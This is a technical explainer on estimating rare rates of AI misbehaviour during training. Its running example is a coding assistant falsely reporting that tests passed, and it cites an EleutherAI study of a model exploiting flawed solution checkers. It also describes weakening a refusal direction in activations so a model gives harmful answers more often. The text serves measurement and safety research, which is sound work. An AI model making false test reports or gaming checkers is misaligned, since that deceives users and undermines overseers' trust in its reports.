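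The reward in those experiments encouraged the behaviour, so the variation may differ in size under a penalty. But the same process could produce large differences between runs when the penalty's classifier misses some false claims. The behaviour may die out in a run where few of the missed claims appear early on, and may spread in a run where several appear and score above average.

Suppose the final rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer compares one run that used the penalty with one that didn't, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 5.7 points. Drawing 73,000 rollouts from each final checkpoint would not reduce that error. Detecting an average effect of 5 points would take about ten runs of each kind.

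A few successful runs are also weak evidence that a penalty is reliable. If it fails in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed. By the same reasoning as for zero false claims, three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. If more runs are too expensive, the developer should limit the conclusion to the one model already trained.

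### What the same precision costs with exemplars

Exemplar scoring needs far fewer responses, because the developer needs only enough exemplars to estimate their average change in log-probability:

number of exemplars = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the changes)² / (average change)²

A fall in the behaviour rate from 2% to 1.8% lowers its logarithm by 0.105 nats. If the changes vary by 0.5 nats across exemplars, about 180 exemplars are enough to detect an average shift of that size. Scoring them at two checkpoints takes 360 forward passes, while detecting the fall by sampling takes about 146,000 complete rollouts.

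When a model answers a multiple-choice benchmark question with a single token, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token directly, which avoids sampling noise. That probability is the model's success rate on the question, whereas an exemplar's score is still biased by changes in wording.

Adding exemplars doesn't shrink that bias, and a spread of 0.5 nats implies that the bias is about as large as the effect. On a single prompt, the differences between exemplars come entirely from wording. If those differences are normally distributed, the bias, which is the KL term, is half their variance, or 0.125 nats. An average fall of 0.105 nats would then mean that the behaviour rate had risen by about 2%.

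Averaging probability ratios, a form of importance sampling, can correct for this while the wording has changed only slightly. But the correction depends on the exemplars including the wordings that matter later. If one in 1,000 false reports at the start of training said "All checks are green", a set of 180 exemplars would have an 84% chance of containing none of them. That wording could later make up most of the false claims, and the scores would not reflect it.

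The spread may be much larger than 0.5 nats. In the earlier example with two wordings, the changes have a standard deviation of 1.73 nats, so detecting an average shift of 0.105 nats would take about 2,100 exemplars. The log-probabilities of exemplars from the same prompt tend to change together, which raises the number further, as it does for rollouts.

Collecting exemplars also requires sampling. At a rate of 2%, the developer needs about 9,000 rollouts from the starting checkpoint to find 180 false reports, but can then score those reports at every later checkpoint. Bracketing the change requires a second set from the later checkpoint, which takes about 10,000 more rollouts. The total is still much less than 146,000, but the bracket can confirm a fall from 2% to 1.8% only if the wording of the false reports has barely changed.

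## Estimating rates too low to count

If an assistant makes a false claim once in 100,000 responses, a developer needs nearly five million rollouts per checkpoint to detect a halving of that rate by counting. Importance sampling can sometimes detect it with far fewer. The developer samples responses from a different model and classifies them as usual, then uses log-probabilities to weight each response that contains a false claim by how likely the checkpoint is to write it, relative to the model that was sampled.

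### Reweighting old rollouts

The cheapest samples are the rollouts from the starting checkpoint, because the developer has already run and classified them. Each one gets an *importance weight*, which is its probability under the later checkpoint divided by its probability under the checkpoint that produced it:

w(y) = π_k(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

If the later checkpoint would write a response three times as often, that response counts three times. Averaging the weights over random false reports from the starting model gives

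mean w = Σ [π₀(y) / P₀(B)] × [π_k(y) / π₀(y)] = P_k(B) / P₀(B)

where the sum runs over every y in B. The starting probabilities cancel, which leaves the later behaviour rate divided by the starting one. In the example with two wordings, the average weight is 0.95, which is correct, whereas the average log-probability suggested a drop of more than 80%.

The calculation needs the same forward passes as exemplar scoring. The developer scores each false report under both checkpoints, subtracts the log-probabilities, and exponentiates each difference before averaging. The weight must cover everything the assistant wrote, including its reasoning and commands. As in exemplar scoring, it excludes command output. Angell and colleagues give the version for reasoning models, which uses the joint probability of the sampled trace and the answer. This avoids the intractable sum over all possible traces,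 but the weight then has to cover a longer text.

Reweighting works best between neighbouring checkpoints. If 20% of 900 rollouts from the earlier checkpoint make the false claim, and the weights of those rollouts average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated rate falls from 20% to 19%. The standard error of that change is about 0.16 percentage points, because both rates come from the same responses. With 900 fresh rollouts from each checkpoint, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and detecting the fall by counting would take about 25,000 rollouts per checkpoint.

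Exponentiating magnifies any difference between the engines' log-probabilities. 8-bit sampling can produce a gap of 0.8 nats over 40 tokens, which changes a weight by a factor of 2.2. A gap of 8.9 nats changes it by a factor of more than 7,000. As with exemplars, the old rollouts should come from a sampler without truncation.

### When a few weights dominate

A large sample is worth little if one or two responses carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

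effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of responses when all the weights are the same. If nine responses have a weight of 0.1 and a tenth has a weight of 9, it is 9.9² / 81.09, or 1.2, so the ten responses provide little more information than one. In the two-wording example, a set of 200 old false reports would typically contain 150 with a weight of 0.067 and 50 with a weight of 3.6, giving an effective sample size of about 56.

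Long responses make this much worse, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that modest differences at each token can build up into extremely uneven weights. The table assumes that the wording drifts by 0.005 nats per token and that the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed.

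| Length of the false report | Total drift | What 1,000 old reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.2 nats | about 670 |
| 200 tokens | 1 nat | about 135 |
| 600 tokens | 3 nats | 2 or 3 |

Xun and colleagues cite a rule that, under mild conditions, the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate is roughly e^KL divided by the rate at which the sampler shows the behaviour. KL is the divergence KL(π_k(·|B) ‖ π₀(·|B)) between the later wording and the old one. If the wording of a 600-token report drifts by 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 12 nats, and with a starting rate of 20% the developer would need about 800,000 old rollouts. Sampling the later checkpoint directly would take far less effort.

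With too few samples, the estimate is right on average but usually too low. Suppose "All checks are green" appears in 0.02% of responses at the start of training and in 10% later. A thousand old rollouts have an 82% chance of containing no such response, in which case the estimate misses those ten percentage points. If one does appear, it has a weight of 500 and adds 50 points to the estimated rate. Over many repetitions, the average contribution would be the correct ten points.

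The effective sample size does not reveal this problem, because it depends only on the weights of the responses in the sample. If all 200 old false reports used the "I ran" wording, every weight would be 0.067 and the effective sample size would be 200, however common other wordings had become. A better check is to average the weights over all the old rollouts, including the honest ones. That average should be close to 1, because the later checkpoint's probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, it would typically be about 0.9. An average well below 1 means the later checkpoint often writes responses that the old sample doesn't contain, though it doesn't show whether those responses are false claims.

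The developer can limit the weights by sampling from both checkpoints. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the formula for samples from several models, which divides by the average of their probabilities, weighted by each model's share of the sample. If half the rollouts come from the starting checkpoint and half from the later one, the weight is

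w(y) = π_k(y) / [½ π₀(y) + ½ π_k(y)]

which can't exceed 2. "All checks are green" now has a weight of 2.0 instead of 500, and the fresh half of the sample will almost certainly contain it.

### Building a model that misbehaves more often

If the starting checkpoint also shows the behaviour too rarely, its old rollouts contain nothing to reweight. The alternative is to alter a model so that it misbehaves often, sample from that, and correct for the alteration. If q is the distribution of the altered model, the estimate that Angell and colleagues use is

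estimated P(B) = (1/n) Σ [π(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × 1_B(yᵢ)

where 1_B(yᵢ) is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no examples at all. An altered model that shows the behaviour a fifth of the time produces 100 examples, and if their weights average 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000.

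The difference between a model's average internal activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction during generation produces an altered model that refuses less often. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers, but also moves the altered model further from the original and makes the weights more uneven.

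Two adjustments keep the altered model close to the original. The first blends the two models' probabilities at each token. The second switches to the original model after a set number of tokens. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so only the tokens before it affect the weight, which reduces the problem with long responses. Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of their requests, then kept the same settings for the rest.

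The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers, because the comparison figures came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which would include an answer that rare only once on average. On questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, the method also reduced the number of samples needed most where the behaviour was rarest.

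The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering, so a long coding session would be a harder case. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which the assistant's developer has. The developer could use one altered model for several checkpoints by generating and classifying its reports once, scoring them under each checkpoint, and comparing the resulting rates. This works only if the altered model produces the wordings that matter at every checkpoint.

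Finding the examples to build such a model can be difficult. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them by adjusting the model's weights with a smoother training signal that rises as a response gets closer to the behaviour. A penalty on drifting from the original model keeps the importance weights under control. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events below one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, but too coarse to show whether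 a penalty has halved a rate.

### How faithful such samplers are

A model altered to misbehave more often can misbehave differently from the original. For example, a model told to make false claims might announce them bluntly, while the original makes them in passing. PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues' benchmark, measures this difference by comparing a sampler's examples with examples sampled from the original model. To get enough of the latter, they drew 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts. From these they built 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a simple behaviour such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The behaviours' probabilities range from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

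No method both took little compute and produced text close to true examples of the behaviour. System prompts that ask for the behaviour take little compute to find, but the resulting wording stayed far from the true examples however many prompts the researchers tried. Fine-tuning the model on true examples worked better with a large enough budget, but those examples first have to come from ordinary sampling, which takes the compute that the method is supposed to save.

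Angell and colleagues added a direction to the activations, which worked in every run on 12 of the tasks and in none on the other nine. Success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was. For example, the method always worked for swearing and Chinese characters, but always failed for goblins and for contrasts of the form "it's not this, it's that". Its good results on refusals therefore don't guarantee that it would work for false test reports.

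Xun and colleagues also used each sampler to estimate the behaviour's probability from 960 responses. Fine-tuning with its largest budget was the most accurate method, with estimates off by a factor of about four on average. Estimates from the best of many system prompts were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90. Samplers that needed 960 responses or fewer by the e^KL rule had a median error of 7%. Most of the others gave estimates that were too low.

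Counting would have done better than the most accurate sampler with the same number of model runs. Building that sampler took about four million runs for each task. Even on a task with a probability of one in 100,000, four million ordinary responses would contain about 40 examples, which gives a standard error of about 16% of the estimate. A sampler is therefore worth building only if it takes far fewer model runs or serves many measurements.

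Every method did worse when Xun and colleagues allowed longer responses, of up to 2,048 tokens, and used a language-model judge to identify two more complicated behaviours, even though both behaviours were more common than many in the main benchmark. A coding assistant's reports and reasoning are more like these longer tasks than the short ones.

### Copying promising responses

Another approach leaves the model unaltered and changes which partial responses it continues. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses with equal weights and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause they group the partial responses by the model's internal activations or by a score for the behaviour. They then copy responses in small groups and drop some from large ones, so that every group has about the same number.

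Each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose ten of 1,000 partial reports, with a combined weight of 0.01, seem to be leading to a false claim. After copying, that group might have 500 members with a weight of 0.00002 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour. It is right on average whatever the grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisier.

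In a test with toxic children's stories, which had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping gave an average over 40 runs that was within 1% of the reference rate. With Angell and colleagues' method, the average error was 35%. The difference is weak evidence, because single runs varied so much that even the better average was uncertain by about a quarter. Liu and colleagues estimate that their best groupings made sampling only about twice as efficient as counting in this test, and grouping by the toxicity score alone made it less efficient.

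The method has a practical advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which made toxic stories more than six times as common, they could reuse the same samples. The new estimates were within about 14% of the reference rate with every grouping tested, while reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low. A model altered to produce responses that fit the original definition may rarely produce those that the new definition adds. A developer would face the same situation after revising a classifier to catch a wording it had missed.

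### A direct comparison during training

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared counting, importance sampling and exemplar scoring over one training process. The behaviour they measured was exploiting flaws in the programs that check coding solutions. Each problem had a flawed checker and a secure one, and a solution counted as an exploit if it passed only the flawed one. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, on examples of some kinds of exploit, then tested saved checkpoints on other kinds.

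To estimate low exploit rates, the researchers looked for openings to the model's reasoning that would lead to an exploit. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on problems paired directly with exploits, leaving out any reasoning. When this copy then reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led towards an exploit but still resembled the original model's style. They gave the first few words of that reasoning to the checkpoint under test, let it finish, and weighted each resulting exploit by

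probability of the opening under the checkpoint / probability of the opening under the copy

The technique is called reasoning interpolation. Longer openings lead to exploits more often, but the model is less likely to produce them. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time and had an average log-probability of −15.8. With 100-word openings, the exploit rate rose to 18.6%, but the average log-probability fell to −145.9.

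The researchers compared these estimates with exploit rates counted from up to 64 ordinary attempts per problem:

| Checkpoint | Counted exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by about two to five orders of magnitude. They were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the counted rate rose by half. Each early estimate was based on only one to ten exploits with very uneven weights. The later estimates above 100% are possible because the formula has no upper limit, so a few large weights can push the average past 1.

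The first counted rate is also uncertain, because it came from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. But even the lower end of a 95% interval for that rate is thousands of times higher than the estimate.

The main cause was that the openings all introduced deliberate exploitation, so early in training they missed the most common way that exploits arose. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such words, and many seemed accidental. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked them. A false test report could also be either deliberate or accidental. A sampler built from reasoning that plans to deceive the user may miss cases where the assistant simply assumes it ran the tests.

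The estimates were much better at predicting which kinds of exploit would become common. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would later exceed 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case that exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

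| Measurement used for the slope | First two checkpoints | First three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, reasoning from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, reasoning from a different model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Exemplar scoring did no better than guessing. The researchers scored the example exploits immediately after the prompt, whereas the model normally reasons before answering. The result is good evidence against scoring a reasoning model's answers without any reasoning, but exemplars that include the model's own reasoning might have done better.

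There were only 16 cases, six of which exceeded 10%. If the cases were independent, guessing would produce AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the figures from 0.27 to 0.63 are compatible with guessing, while 0.90 and 1.00 are not. The task was also easy, because eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10% came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and maths, so a measurement could score well by telling the two models apart. Only two came from the model trained on exploits, which EleutherAI says is too few for confidence.

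The training also differed from a penalty in that it used supervised fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning, and it made the behaviour more common. The study therefore supports watching the slope for early signs that false claims are returning, but it gives no direct evidence that a falling slope means a penalty has worked. Deliberate false claims could become rarer while accidental ones continued, and openings that contain only deliberate reasoning would not show this.

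### When to reweight and when to sample more

To measure a change between neighbouring checkpoints, reweighting old rollouts is worth trying first, because it takes only forward passes. The average weight over all the rollouts should be close to 1, and the false reports should have an effective sample size of at least several dozen. A small batch of fresh rollouts is still needed to look for wordings that are missing from the old sample. If one turns up, the developer should include the fresh rollouts in the estimate and use the formula for a mixture of checkpoints.

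If either check fails and the behaviour occurs at least once in a few thousand responses, it is usually better to run more rollouts. Counting behaviour this rare takes a lot of compute for a coding assistant, but it requires no assumptions about wording. Ordinary sampling also covers many prompts at once, whereas a sampler that works on one prompt may fail on another.

At much lower rates, a purpose-built sampler can show that a behaviour still exists and what it might look like, but not that it is rare. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is right on average, so the chance that it is 20 or more times the true rate is at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on the true rate with 95% confidence, if the classifier is accurate. This holds even if the sampler misses some wordings, because that only lowers the estimate. There is no similar upper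 limit on the true rate.

Whether an estimate is too high or too low matters because the two errors have different consequences. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models and estimated how often random inputs would produce a particular token, with probabilities down to one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest tokens, so it returned exactly zero. A different method tended to overestimate. It could score better than a less biased method when they penalised underestimates heavily, but it usually scored worse when they penalised both kinds of error about equally. For a safety decision, an estimate of zero from a sampler that found nothing is the least useful result, since it may only mean that the sampler missed the inputs that produce the behaviour.

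An upper limit on the rate has to come from ordinary rollouts. Suppose the developer finds no false claims in 30,000 rollouts on different prompts, while an altered model gives an estimate of one in 500,000 for the same kind of request. The rollouts give an upper limit of one in 10,000, and the altered model gives a lower limit of one in ten million, each with 95% confidence. If one in 10,000 is too high to accept, the developer has to draw more ordinary rollouts, because a smaller estimate from the altered model would not reduce the upper limit.
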